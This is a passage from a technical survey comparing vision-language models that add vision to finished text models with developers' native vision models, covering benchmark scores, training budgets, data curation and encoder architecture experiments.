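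The lack of improvement from 14B to 32B may be due to too little training. In every Qwen3 run, the loss stayed on a plateau for hundreds of steps and then fell abruptly. In one 14B run, it fell from 0.75 to 0.50 in 27 steps. The 8B and 14B models left the plateau after about 700 of the 2,048 training steps. The 32B model left it after about 1,100 and ended with a higher loss than the 14B model. Someone who stopped a run on the plateau would badly underestimate what the adapter could do.

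GLM-5.2 and Nemotron-3-Ultra score about 12 points above this group on MMMU-Pro. They were also allowed to reason at much greater length, and the team trained them with different software and rewards, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from their size.

### The share recovered on real scores

The natural comparison for GLM-5.2 would be GLM-5V-Turbo, a model of the same generation from the same developer, Z.ai, with vision trained in from pretraining. But *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026) gives no MMMU-Pro score. It reports only a 1.8% gain from reinforcement learning across four tests that include MMMU-Pro. Its result tables cover coding, using tools and operating software, none of which Lee and colleagues tested.

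Kimi K2.6 is the next best comparison because it uses the same encoder. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6*, a copy of the developer's model card, lists 79.4% on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3 has a closer match, because the Qwen team built its own vision models on the Qwen3 language models. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists scores of 60.4% at 8B and 68.1% at 32B for the versions that reason before answering, and 55.9% and 65.3% without long reasoning.

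Applying the formula for the share recovered, with the blind score as the floor, gives:

| Retrofit | Native model | Floor | Retrofit score | Native score | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Kimi K2.6 | 42.3 | 56.8 | 79.4 | 0.39 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | Kimi K2.6 | 39.7 | 56.9 | 79.4 | 0.43 |
| GLM-5.3 | Kimi K2.6 | 41.9 | 62.9 | 79.4 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.2 to 31.9 | 41.3 | 60.4 | 0.33 to 0.60 |
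| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-32B | 12.2 to 31.9 | 43.4 | 68.1 | 0.32 to 0.56 |

The Qwen3 rows have ranges because Lee and colleagues plot the blind scores without printing the numbers. The lower limit for the blind score is random guessing, and the upper limit is the 4B model's score with images. The upper limit assumes that images did not lower the 4B model's score and that the blind score is the same at every size. Language models of this kind usually do better than guessing on MMMU-Pro, so the true shares are probably below the top of each range.

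None of the pairs had identical test conditions. Kimi K2.6's score is an average over three runs with up to 98,304 tokens per answer, while the GLM and Nemotron scores are from single runs with a higher limit. The GLM-5.2 and Nemotron runs used the highest reasoning setting, but no reasoning setting was set for the GLM-5.3 run. The frozen Qwen3 models were limited to 6,144 tokens per answer and always chose the most likely next token. That limit is tight for a reasoning model, but at most 2% of answers were unreadable, so it probably cut off few answers. Lee and colleagues specify the standard version of MMMU-Pro, whereas the tables for Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL don't specify the version.

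A larger problem with the first three rows is that Kimi K2.6 is a different language model, with a trillion parameters and an unknown blind score. Nobody knows what GLM-5.2 would score if Z.ai had trained vision into it. A score of 75% would make the share 0.44, and a score of 83% would make it 0.36.

The Qwen3 pairs avoid this problem and also help explain the gap. Qwen's developers also added vision to a finished text model, so the gap is mostly the effect of resources, B − C in the earlier notation. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, they first trained only the projector, on 67 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as the retrofit used in its first stage. They then trained all the weights on about 2.1 trillion more. The gap of 19 points at 8B and 25 points at 32B therefore reflects both more data and training the language model's own weights.

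The adapter does much worse on BLINK than on MMMU-Pro. Across the single-image and multi-image questions combined, GLM-5.2 scores 44.3% with images and 39.4% without, while Qwen3-VL-32B scores 68.5%. The adapter therefore recovers 0.17 of the gap between GLM-5.2 without images and Qwen3-VL-32B. Even Qwen3-VL-2B scores 57.2%, and Nemotron-3-Ultra with its adapter scores 51.0%. The Qwen team may average the BLINK tasks differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. A strong language model can use knowledge and reasoning to make up for weak vision on MMMU-Pro, but mostly not on BLINK.

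### A thousand examples of one task

The low BLINK scores partly reflect the adapter's training data. For each of nine tasks, Lee and colleagues separately trained the GLM-5.2 projector further on 1,000 examples of that task, keeping everything else frozen.

| Task | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the same point in two photographs | 26.2 | 56.4 |
| Choosing the more similar picture | 57.8 | 84.4 |
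| Matching art styles | 53.8 | 76.9 |
| Matching parts of different objects of one kind | 23.7 | 40.3 |
| Locating objects | 47.5 | 63.1 |
| Matching parts that serve the same function | 23.8 | 33.8 |
| Relative reflectance | 27.6 | 35.8 |
| Jigsaw | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Counting | 40.0 | 45.8 |

The average gain is 16 points. For these tests the team combined each question's images into one picture and took the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier BLINK results. Some of the improvement may come from learning that format. In eight of the nine cases, training on a single task raised the pooled score on the other 13 by 2.5 to 7.4 points, as one would expect if the format had been part of the problem. The smaller gains are also uncertain, because each comes from one run. On other held-out examples of the functional matching task,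 the score fell by 2.8 points instead of rising.

The large gains suggest that the encoder was already capturing the necessary detail, but the projector had not learned to pass it on in a usable form. Some skills also depend on the language model. A frozen Qwen3-32B gained almost as much as GLM-5.2 on the first three tasks, but only 1.4 points on matching parts of different objects, compared with 16.5 for GLM-5.2. This matters to a developer who wants to know what users might add, because a general-purpose adapter can score near chance on a task even when training on a thousand examples would largely fix the problem.

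### Why a text model can use image vectors at all

One reason is that text already contains a good deal of information about the visual world and how to reason about it. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 340 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then gave every model the same visual training, adding a projector for image input and fine-tuning on a mixture of text and image examples. Models trained on more text generally answered more image questions correctly.

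The kind of text also mattered. Han and colleagues trained 16 models, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source. The models that did best on spatial and counting tasks were trained on code, mathematics or academic writing, or on text full of visual description, such as writing about art and food. From these and other experiments, they distinguish two kinds of visual prior, meaning knowledge useful for vision that a model learns before it sees an image. The reasoning prior comes mainly from code, mathematics and academic text, and keeps growing with more of it. The perception prior comes from broad, varied text, and perception itself depends more on the encoder and the visual training data.

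This division fits the adapter results. Going from Qwen3-4B to 14B added 13 points on MMMU-Pro and 5 on single-image BLINK. GLM-5.2 is more than 20 times the size of Qwen3-32B but scored no higher on single-image BLINK. A frozen language model keeps its full reasoning ability, but its perception is limited by what comes through the projector. The comparison isn't exact, because Han and colleagues did not freeze their models' language weights during fine-tuning.

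Lee and colleagues also examined GLM-5.2's internals to see whether the language model assembles concepts such as "dog" from raw visual features or receives them ready-made. A common tool for this is the logit lens, which compares a layer's internal vector with each word's vector at the model's output. In a photograph of a dog on grass, this method finds "grass" across the whole image in the early layers, and "dog" starts to become the best match for the dog itself only in the middle layers. The language model therefore appears to build the concept gradually.

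But the logit lens assumes that early layers represent words in the same way as the output does. The team's alternative, the Jacobian lens, asks how a small change at layer ℓ would affect the final score of a word w. Its direction for that word is

v(w, ℓ) = average of ∂(u_w · h_final) / ∂h_ℓ

where u_w is the word's output vector, h_ℓ the internal vector at layer ℓ and h_final the one at the end. The average is over 23 images. Read this way, the dog's patches already correspond to "dog" by layer 12 of 78. A simple linear classifier applied to the projector's output also separates the object from the background almost perfectly, with a score of 0.96 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and the language model's layers add at most 0.03.

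To check that these directions affect the answer, the team added the "cat" direction at the image positions of dog pictures. The model then ranked "cat" above "dog" in at least 22 of 24 tests, and it still reported the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12. Other directions of the same strength changed at most one answer in 24. The team concludes that the encoder and projector supply the concepts and the language model translates them into words.

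The evidence supports that conclusion reasonably well for common objects in GLM-5.2, but it may not hold for adapters in general. The same intervention changed at most 1 of 12 answers in the 4B, 8B and 14B Qwen3 models, although those models described the original images correctly. The conclusion also may not extend to harder visual tasks, since telling a dog from grass is much easier than reading a circuit diagram.

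If most of the visual processing happens before the language model, then much of the retrofit's vision comes from the developer of Kimi K2.6, who supplied the encoder and the projector that served as a starting point. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed by producing the reference answers for the maths problems. Lee and colleagues tested only one family of encoders, so they can't say how well the recipe would work with an encoder that didn't come from a native model.

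## Do community vision models match the developer's own on the same backbone?

Groups with more compute can, like developers, train the language model together with the encoder and projector instead of freezing it. Several have done this with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight text model with 8 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen team. The Qwen team also built its own vision model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on a Qwen3 backbone, so both sides had nearly the same starting point. The best-documented retrofit, Molmo2-8B, averages 81.7 across 11 image benchmarks, about the same as Qwen3-VL-8B's 81.2. But within that average, Molmo2-8B is 17 points behind on college-level questions and 24 points ahead on one counting test.

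As with the frozen Qwen3 adapters, any gap here mostly reflects resources, not timing.

### The developer's budget

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* divides the vision training into four stages, with one set of budgets for the whole model family.

| Stage | Weights trained | Training tokens | Maximum input length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment | Projector | 67 billion | 8,192 |
| Multimodal pretraining | All | About 1 trillion | 8,192 |
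| Long-context pretraining | All | About 1 trillion | 32,768 |
| Ultra-long-context adaptation | All | 100 billion | 262,144 |

The alignment stage uses captions, pictures of well-known things and images of text. The second stage adds web documents with their pictures, questions about images, science and maths problems, and plain text to protect the model's language ability. The third stage uses a larger share of plain text and much more video, and the last stage concentrates on long videos and documents.

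Outsiders can copy the architecture, including DeepStack, which adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. The data is harder to copy. The developer collected more than 60 million school and undergraduate exercises, generated over 12 million worked solutions to problems with pictures, and used 30 million in-house images for text recognition. It also reused text and code from Qwen3's training, which are not included with the downloadable weights.

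The team then used supervised fine-tuning on about 1.2 million samples, distillation from stronger models and reinforcement learning. The distillation used only text, but the team reports that it also improved reasoning about images. The training system ran on up to 10,000 GPUs.

### The outsiders' budgets

Molmo2-8B comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a large non-profit, and the University of Washington. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three training stages. The first was 32,000 steps on image captions, pointing at objects and some plain text. The second was 30,000 steps on a mixture of images, video and text, and the third was 2,000 steps on longer inputs. With 128 full sequences per step, the last two stages come to about 72 billion tokens. Even if the first stage used sequences as long as those in the second, which is generous for single captioned images,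 the total would be about 140 billion, or roughly 6% of the Qwen team's 2.2 trillion.

Ai2 put much of its effort into human annotation. Annotators described videos aloud, and other models cleaned up the descriptions and added detail, producing captions that averaged 924 words. Annotators also answered over 650,000 requests to point at something in a video. The team didn't train on the outputs of proprietary vision models, but it did use Claude Sonnet 4.5, a proprietary model, to draft answers from text captions. Annotators then accepted or refined the drafts.

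Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2025), from Tsinghua University and the technology company Tencent, took the opposite approach to distillation in *Bee*. They built Bee-8B on Qwen3-8B, with the same type of vision encoder as Qwen3-VL-8B. They collected about 24 million image-text pairs from public datasets and reduced them to 15 million. Qwen2.5-VL, the Qwen team's previous vision model, generated most of the 12.1 million shorter reasoning answers, and proprietary models generated 2.9 million longer ones. The Qwen team also used Qwen2.5-VL to prepare data for Qwen3-VL, so its release gave outsiders one of the tools used to build Qwen3-VL.

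A third candidate, InternVL3.5-8B, probably also uses Qwen3-8B, but this is less certain than for the other two. Zhang and colleagues class it as semi-open, meaning its developers release the weights but not the training data. It is a useful supporting comparison, but the case for or against retrofits shouldn't depend on it.

### Scores by ability

Most scores in the table below come from Clark and colleagues, who used developers' published results where they could, then results from other papers, and ran the remaining tests themselves. The test settings therefore differ, and the label "Qwen3-VL-8B" could refer to either the version that reasons at length or the one that answers directly.

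Two rows, human preference and MDU, each follow a single protocol. For the human preference study, Ai2 collected over 105,000 ratings of pairs of answers. MDU is a set of 23,146 document tasks in five European languages. In *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models*, Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues (2026) ran 45 open-weight models on it themselves, though not Molmo2 or Bee.

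| Ability | Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | Molmo2-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| College-level questions | MMMU | 69.6 | 53.0 | 73.4 |
| Maths with pictures | MathVista | 77.2 | 58.9 | 78.4 |
| Documents | DocVQA | 96.1 | 93.2 | 92.3 |
| Documents, single protocol | MDU | 63.7 | – | 58.9 |
| Text in photographs | TextVQA | 82.8 | 85.7 | 78.2 |
| Counting | CountBench | 90.4 | 93.7 | 79.6 |
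| Counting | PixMo-Count | 65.0 | 88.5 | 61.9 |
| Spatial and other perception | BLINK | 69.1 | 51.3 | 59.5 |
| Several images | MuirBench | 64.4 | 63.7 | 55.8 |
| Several images | MMIU | 35.3 | 54.2 | 49.4 |
| Short videos | Average of 6 tests | 65.3 | 69.9 | 63.0 |
| Long videos | Average of 7 tests | 63.5 | 64.1 | 57.1 |
| Human preference, single protocol | Elo rating | 1054 | 1057 | 941 |

### College-level questions

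Molmo2-8B is furthest behind on questions that require knowledge and several steps of reasoning. Clark and colleagues suggest that it lacked training data for reasoning about images, which the Qwen team had plenty of.

The share recovered here is low, at 0.62 with random guessing (about 26% on MMMU) as the floor. It would fall to 0.44 if the floor were instead a blind Qwen3-8B score of, say, 40%. The frozen Qwen3-8B with an adapter recovered between 0.33 and 0.60 on the harder MMMU-Pro, so Ai2's much larger effort may not have come any closer to the native model on exam questions. The tests differ, but this is plausible because the adapter left the language model's own reasoning intact.

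Bee-8B is a test of whether more reasoning data would close this gap, since its training data includes 2.9 million long answers with detailed reasoning. Zhang and colleagues report that it is competitive with InternVL3.5-8B and better on some benchmarks. They evaluated their own model, so the result needs independent confirmation. If it holds, Molmo2-8B's deficit comes largely from Ai2's decision not to distil from stronger vision models, and outside developers who do distil could avoid much of it.

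InternVL3.5-8B scores 3.8 points above Qwen3-VL-8B on MMMU, but a difference in settings could account for much of that gap. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, scores 78.1 when it reasons at length and 76.0 when it answers directly.

### Documents and text

All three models score above 92% on DocVQA, which asks questions about scanned pages, so the test barely separates them. MDU leaves more room for differences to show, since the best of the 45 models averages only 69.0. MDU's 13 tasks include transcribing text, finding names, reading tables and charts, translating pages and marking where parts of a page are.

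Qwen3-VL-8B leads InternVL3.5-8B by 4.8 points on MDU, but at 4 billion parameters InternVL3.5 leads Qwen3-VL by 59.2 to 57.2. The benchmark may favour Qwen models, because a Qwen3.5 model wrote most of the questions and reference answers. Gabburo and colleagues estimate that Qwen models average 7.8 points more than other models of the same size. The Qwen advantage is 8.7 points on tasks scored against a reference answer and 2.7 points on the two tasks where the form of the answer matters less.

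Qwen3-VL-8B leads InternVL3.5-8B by only 0.9 points on locating page elements and 2.2 on summaries that must satisfy a condition such as a word limit. At larger sizes, InternVL3.5 is well ahead on both tasks. Its 38-billion-parameter version scores 54.0 on locating elements and 87.5 on summaries, while Qwen3-VL-32B scores 37.6 and 78.8.

Two tasks are weak evidence for a ranking, and obeying a word limit has little to do with vision. Still, some of Qwen3-VL-8B's lead is probably real. Its largest advantage, 11.8 points, is on questions about figures and charts, where the scoring compares numbers and style should matter less. Human reviewers judged 91% of the reference examples for that task acceptable. The MDU results suggest that the two models are close on documents, with Qwen3-VL-8B somewhat better at reading charts.

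### Counting and pointing

Molmo2-8B leads by 23.5 points on PixMo-Count, but Ai2 created that dataset and trained the model on its training portion. On CountBench, which Ai2 did not create, the lead is only 3.3 points. The larger lead mostly reflects training on one kind of question, much as a thousand examples raised the frozen adapter's scores on individual BLINK tasks.

This kind of practice can still give a released backbone an ability that the developer's own model barely has. When Ai2 asked models to point to objects or events in videos, Molmo2-8B scored 38.4, Google's proprietary Gemini 3 Pro 20.0 and Qwen3-VL-8B 1.5. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's points that are correct with the share of the correct points it finds. Ai2 designed the test, which has only 181 examples, and wrote the training data to match. But Clark and colleagues also tried several prompts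 and answer formats for the other models, and none worked well. A developer's own vision model therefore isn't an upper limit on what outsiders can add to its backbone, even with a small fraction of its budget.

### Spatial perception and several images

Molmo2-8B trails Qwen3-VL by 17.8 points on BLINK. This gap may overstate the weakness of the training method, because Molmo2-4B, trained the same way on a smaller backbone, scores 57.5, six points more than the 8B model. At 4 billion parameters, the gap is 8.3 points.

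BLINK also tests much more than spatial perception. On the spatial part of Point-Bench, where a model must point to a described location in an image, Molmo2-8B scores 71.3 and people score 83.6. The public leaderboard lists 65.6 for a Qwen3-VL model without giving its size. So neither community models nor the developer's own have a consistent lead on spatial perception.

The multi-image results have a similar problem. Molmo2-8B beats Qwen3-VL-8B by 18.9 points on MMIU, but Qwen3-VL-8B scores only 35.3, below the 43.2 of the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. A larger model from the same family would normally do better, so there may have been a problem with the test settings. On MuirBench, Qwen3-VL-8B does not fall below Qwen3-VL-4B, and the two 8B models are less than a point apart.

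Molmo2-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B nearly tie on the average of MuirBench, MMIU and BLINK (56.4 and 56.3), but only because two suspicious scores offset each other.

### Video

On short videos, Molmo2-8B leads by 4.6 points on average and scores higher on five of the six tests. The long-video average is level, but Molmo2-8B leads by 10.1 points on VideoEvalPro and trails by 7.8 on EgoSchema and 5.2 on LVBench.

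Clark and colleagues say their long-video results trail those of the best open-weight models because few open training videos are longer than ten minutes and because their compute was limited. One of their experiments supports the compute explanation. Training Molmo2-4B for a final 2,000 steps on longer inputs raised its long-video average from 64.4 to 67.4, but lowered its score for detailed video description from 42.3 to 39.9. Inputs in that stage were up to 36,864 tokens long, about a seventh of the length used in the last stage of Qwen3-VL's pretraining.

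Human raters rated Molmo2-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B about equally. The difference of 3 Elo points means they would prefer Molmo2-8B in about 50.4% of comparisons. They would prefer Qwen3-VL-8B to InternVL3.5-8B in about 66%. Ai2 ran the study and selected mostly open-ended questions, which suit a model trained on long, detailed answers. If the questions don't call for exam-style reasoning, where Molmo2-8B is weakest, raters also can't easily reward it.

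### The same training on two backbones

Ai2 also trained Molmo2-O-7B on OLMo, its own open language model. Under the definition used here, that makes Molmo2-O-7B native and Molmo2-8B a retrofit, even though the same team trained both with the same method. The retrofit scores higher on most tests. It gets 53.0 on MMMU, compared with 45.8 for the native version, and averages 81.7 on the 11 image benchmarks, compared with 79.7.

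The backbones differ slightly in size, but the more likely reason is that Qwen3-8B is the stronger language model. An outsider can pick the best backbone available, while a developer building a native model usually has to use its own. A native model therefore won't necessarily score higher, and comparing vision models on different backbones can reverse the apparent effect of retrofitting.

### An earlier case: Llama 3

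Community models built on Llama 3 had far smaller budgets. *LLaVA-MORE* (Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues, 2025) added vision to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and several other language models. The team, from two Italian universities and a research institute, used 16 GPUs. It trained an adapter on 558,000 image-caption pairs, then trained the adapter and language model together on instructions involving images, keeping the vision encoder frozen throughout. The method and settings came from LLaVA-1.5, an earlier open vision model, so the experiment largely isolates the effect of a newer backbone.

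| Model | MMMU | TextVQA | AI2D (diagrams) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.2 | 58.2 | 56.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 method on Llama 3 8B | 37.3 | 57.6 | 60.7 |
| LLaVA-MORE on Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4 | 58.4 | 61.8 |
| LLaVA-MORE on Phi-4, 3.8B | 38.8 | 54.0 | 61.1 |

The newer backbone raised scores on exam questions (MMMU) and diagrams (AI2D) by about five points but barely improved the reading of text in photographs. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra reasoning training scored 38.1 on MMMU, no better than the ordinary one. Phi-4, with less than half as many parameters, scored nearly the same as Llama 3.1 on MMMU and AI2D. With so little visual training, then, a better language model could improve the results only slightly.

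Molmo2-8B scores 53.0, 85.7 and 95.8 on the same three tests. Part of the rise comes from its newer backbone, and part from training on questions like those in TextVQA and AI2D. But the 27-point gain on TextVQA is much too large to come from the backbone alone, given how little the change to Llama 3 helped. Vision training by outsiders improved greatly between the two projects, mainly because Ai2 had the resources to do far more of it.

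Meta released its own vision model from this generation, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, in 2024. It is a less natural counterpart than Qwen3-VL-8B because Meta kept the language model frozen, whereas Cocchi and colleagues updated theirs. A gap between the two would reflect both Meta's larger budget and the difference in design. The Llama 3 retrofits are therefore better evidence of what a small academic budget could achieve than of the gap with the developer's own model.

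### Models without a text-only version

Comparisons on a shared backbone need a text-only model that outsiders can extend. No such model exists if a developer trains on images from the start and never releases a text-only version, as may be the case for Qwen3.5. Outsiders can still train the released model further on images, but the results would show only how much they improved an ability the model already had.

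The remaining option is to compare the new model with vision models built on older text models, but this mixes the effect of training on images earlier with the effects of every other change between generations. On MDU, Qwen3.5-9B averages 64.2 and Qwen3-VL-8B 63.7, while at 4 billion parameters the newer model leads by 63.4 to 57.2. Because a Qwen3.5 model wrote most of the reference answers, the two tasks that depend less on the form of the answer are a useful check. At 4 billion parameters, the newer and older models score almost the same on both tasks, with 39.0 and 37.4 for locating page elements and 79.5 and 80.1 for conditional summaries. Among the larger models, however, Qwen3.5-27B leads Qwen3-VL-32B by 61.6 to 37.6 on the first task and 82.2 to 78.8 on the second. Newer text data or better fine-tuning could explain that improvement as easily as earlier training on images.

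## Is training data or architecture responsible for the vision gap?

The evidence so far suggests that training data is mostly responsible. In *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), the data-curation company DatologyAI changed only the training data of a small vision retrofit, which closed more than 80% of the gap between the model's average score and Qwen3-VL's. However, more than half of the improvement came from four tests of locating things in images. Architecture seems to matter less, as long as the model has some parameters used only for images.

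If outsiders fall short because their captions, questions and answers are worse, better data should close most of the gap with no change to the network. If the cause is how their models take in images, changing the encoder should improve the scores, while better data should leave most of the gap in place. A gap caused by data should also last longer, since private data is harder to copy than a published architecture.

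### The same model with different data

The DatologyAI team attached SigLIP 2, an openly available vision encoder, to Qwen3 language models. It trained the projector and language model together on 25 billion tokens in a single stage. The baseline data was about 10 million examples from MAmmoTH-VL, an open collection of questions and answers about images. For the curated version, the team removed duplicates and poor examples, changed the mix of data types and added synthetic examples, then trained on the same number of tokens. The scores below are averages over 20 public benchmarks and three training runs.

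| Size | Baseline data | Curated data | Qwen3-VL | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B | 48.9 | 61.9 | – | – |
| 2B | 53.8 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 0.87 |
| 4B | 54.7 | 68.7 | 71.8 | 0.82 |

These shares aren't comparable with the shares recovered in earlier sections, because the floor here is a retrofit trained on ordinary data rather than a blind score. The data still has a large effect. The 1B model with curated data beat the 4B model with baseline data by 7.2 points.

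Four of the 20 benchmarks require the model to mark where something is in an image. The averages for the 2B model imply that its score rose from about 31 to 65 on those four and from 59.5 to 65.6 on the other 16. The four location benchmarks therefore account for about 58% of the total gain.

How much of the gap the data closed on the other 16 depends on Qwen3-VL-2B's average score on the location tests. If it averaged 65, as the curated model did, the data closed about 73% of the remaining gap. If it averaged 50, the data closed about half, and if it averaged 75, the data closed all of it.

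Data curation made the model better at locating objects, but this is a fairly narrow skill. The model trained on the baseline data usually found the right object but drew a poor box around it. The centre of its box fell inside the object 70% of the time, and curation raised this to 91%. On a strict test of how closely the box fits, curation raised the score from 15% to 70%.

The other gains don't look like the result of training for the tests. The team used 11 of the benchmarks to decide which tasks to emphasise. Excluding the location tests, average scores rose by 4.8 points on those benchmarks and by 7.2 on the nine that played no part in the curation.

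BLINK, one of those nine, improved much less, from 41.7 to 44.8. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists 53.8 for the 2B model when it answers directly and 57.2 when it reasons first, so curation closed only 20 to 25% of the gap to that model. The curated data contained no examples with several images, so the small gain doesn't show that architecture limits BLINK scores. When Lee and colleagues gave their frozen adapter a thousand examples of matching points across two photographs, its score on that task more than doubled without any change to the architecture.

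The remaining average gap is 1.8 points at 2B and 3.1 at 4B, and differences other than architecture may also contribute to it. Qwen3-VL-2B used about 87 times as much training compute, and the Qwen team added fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning, which DatologyAI did not. Qwen3-VL also has the DeepStack connections between encoder and language model. If all of these helped, architecture explains less than a fifth of the original gap on these tests. Encoder size can't be the reason, since the Qwen team used a 300-million-parameter SigLIP 2 for its 2B and 4B models and DatologyAI used the 400-million-parameter version.

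That limit would be too low if the test settings understated Qwen3-VL's ability. On a separate set of open-ended questions, Qwen3-VL-2B reached the output limit on 20.1% of queries, compared with 4.9% for the curated model. Similar cut-offs on the benchmarks would have lowered its score. InternVL3.5-2B also scores surprisingly low, averaging 55.6, which is less than two points above the baseline retrofit, despite about 17 times the compute of DatologyAI's model. The benchmarks or their settings may not suit every developer's model.

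### Comparing open datasets

*DataComp-VLM* (Farina, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026) studied data on a larger scale, collecting 160 datasets with 6 trillion multimodal tokens. In its standard competition, participants choose how to filter, mix and format the data, then train models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on fixed budgets of 6.25 to 200 billion tokens. In the team's own experiments, the proportions of each kind of data mattered more than filtering. Mixtures with more instruction data (tasks paired with answers) did better than mixtures with more captions, and the advantage grew with scale.

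The resulting 8B model averages 63.6% on 33 tests, 5.4 points more than with FineVision, which had been the best open dataset. That is a demanding comparison, because *FineVision* had already removed duplicates and checked the data for overlap with 66 public benchmarks. But because it compares two open datasets, it can't show how much of the gap to a developer's own model remains.

The gain was much smaller at 2 billion parameters. The model card for that version, mlfoundations' *dcvlm-2b-model*, compares the two datasets using the same architecture and number of tokens (25 billion).

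| Ability | FineVision | DataComp-VLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General understanding | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| Knowledge | 62.6 | 60.5 |
| Reading text and charts | 51.9 | 45.8 |
| Vision-centric tasks | 45.8 | 47.3 |
| Multilingual | 40.6 | 44.2 |
| Text only | 46.3 | 47.8 |
| Average | 50.6 | 51.7 |

The new mixture gained 7 points on general understanding and lost 6 on reading text and charts, for a net gain of 1.1. DatologyAI gained 11.7 points at the same size and token count. The tests differ, but the starting data probably matters too. Curation adds a lot to a mixture that lacks something, such as precise boxes around objects, and much less to one that is already good, so one can't subtract a fixed "effect of data" from the gap.

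Finding a good mixture also takes far more compute than training a model on it. Training the 2B model took about 640 H100-hours. EuroHPC JU, the European public body for supercomputing, lists an award of 82,500 node-hours for the project on its page *DataComp for Vision-Language Models (DCVLM)*, where a node is a computer with several GPUs. Commercial developers rarely publish their mixtures in detail, and *DecoupleMix* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes public practice as largely rules of thumb. An open project on this scale lets small groups skip most of the search.

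### Changing the encoder

The Qwen team started its vision encoder from the public SigLIP 2 weights and continued training them on images of varying sizes, so outsiders can start from the same weights. A pretrained encoder also makes architecture and data harder to separate, because replacing it usually changes both. SigLIP 2, for example, was trained on 40 billion image-text samples.

*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* avoids this problem by training every part on the same pool of data. The researchers, from Meta and New York University, tested separately whether an encoder needs earlier training on images, whether images need parameters of their own, and whether those parameters must come before the language model. They scored each design on 16 sets of image questions. The results below are for a 1.7-billion-parameter language model and a total of 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs (arithmetic operations).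 Every design except the plain one without an encoder has 0.4 billion extra parameters.

| Design | Average | Text and charts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate encoder, trained from scratch | 44.4 | 38.2 |
| No encoder | 39.0 | 25.2 |
| No encoder, wider language model | 38.6 | 29.3 |
| Image-only parameters in the first 8 layers | 45.0 | 36.0 |
| Image-only parameters in the last 8 layers | 35.1 | 23.3 |

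Removing the encoder lowered scores by 5.4 points on average and by 13 points on text and charts. Making the language model wider did not help, but putting image-only parameters in its first layers worked as well as a separate encoder. Architecture therefore affects performance, but this effect explains little of the gap between retrofitted and native models, because nearly all retrofitted models already have a separate encoder.

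Pretraining the encoder mattered less. With equal total compute, an encoder that started from random weights did as well as pretrained ones. When the researchers gave an encoder more pretraining without counting it toward the compute total, its accuracy at classifying photographs rose from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the finished model did not answer image questions any better.

The experiment closest to a retrofit started from the text model the researchers had trained on a trillion tokens. The from-scratch encoder beat the pretrained one, mostly on text, charts and questions that depend on visual detail, even though the researchers again did not count the pretrained encoder's earlier training against it. They suggest that the pretrained encoder had missed fine detail, and that a language model already trained to rely on text was slow to correct this.

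This result does not give most outsiders a good reason to discard SigLIP 2. The pretrained encoder in the experiment was the researchers' own and had seen far fewer images than SigLIP 2. The from-scratch encoder also had a long time to learn, since the added training used as much compute as about 330 billion text tokens would. That is more than twice the generous estimate for Molmo2-8B and far more than an adapter project would use. But the result suggests that, for a well-funded retrofitter, the quality of a downloaded encoder need not limit the finished model.

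The same study found that introducing images later in training clearly lowered scores on image questions, even when the number of image examples was fixed. This is evidence against the near-zero effect of timing in the Noetra sweep. Timing could therefore be a third cause of some gaps, alongside data and architecture, but not of the gap with Qwen3-VL, because its developer also added vision late.

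### Removing the encoder at larger scales

The cost of removing the encoder may shrink as models grow. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, compared models with SigLIP 2 and models with no encoder at 11 sizes, using the same data and up to 2.4 billion active parameters. For each design they fitted the lowest loss achievable with compute C:

L(C) = E + K · C^(−γ)

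where E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, K sets the scale of the rest and γ determines how quickly it falls.

The two designs had almost identical text loss. At the largest compute budget in the fit, the design without an encoder needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss on multimodal data. But its loss fell faster as compute increased, and the fitted curves cross at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. If developers train each model on five times the ideal number of tokens, as they often do to get a smaller model that takes less compute to run, the crossing moves to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs. Chen and colleagues estimate that pretraining Kimi K2.5 took around 10²⁵ FLOPs. If the curves hold at that scale, an encoder would give no advantage.

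*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* gives less reason to expect such a crossing. Its models without an encoder needed about three times as much compute as those with one at every size from 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters. Its largest runs used 2.9 × 10²² FLOPs, with images in about 30% of the sequences, so roughly 9 × 10²¹ FLOPs went to multimodal data. The models without an encoder were still behind at that point, which lies between the two predicted crossings.

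The results may differ because the two groups measured different things. The loss used by Chen and colleagues includes science questions and charts, where a model can predict much of the answer from language. The design without an encoder catches up early on those topics, but by their own fits it catches up much later on captions, screenshots and text in images. The other study used image questions and caption loss. Its researchers similarly criticize the earlier finding by Shukor and colleagues that the two designs perform equally well. They argue that averaging caption loss with text loss hid the disadvantage of the design without an encoder, and that the encoder's learning rate may have been too low.

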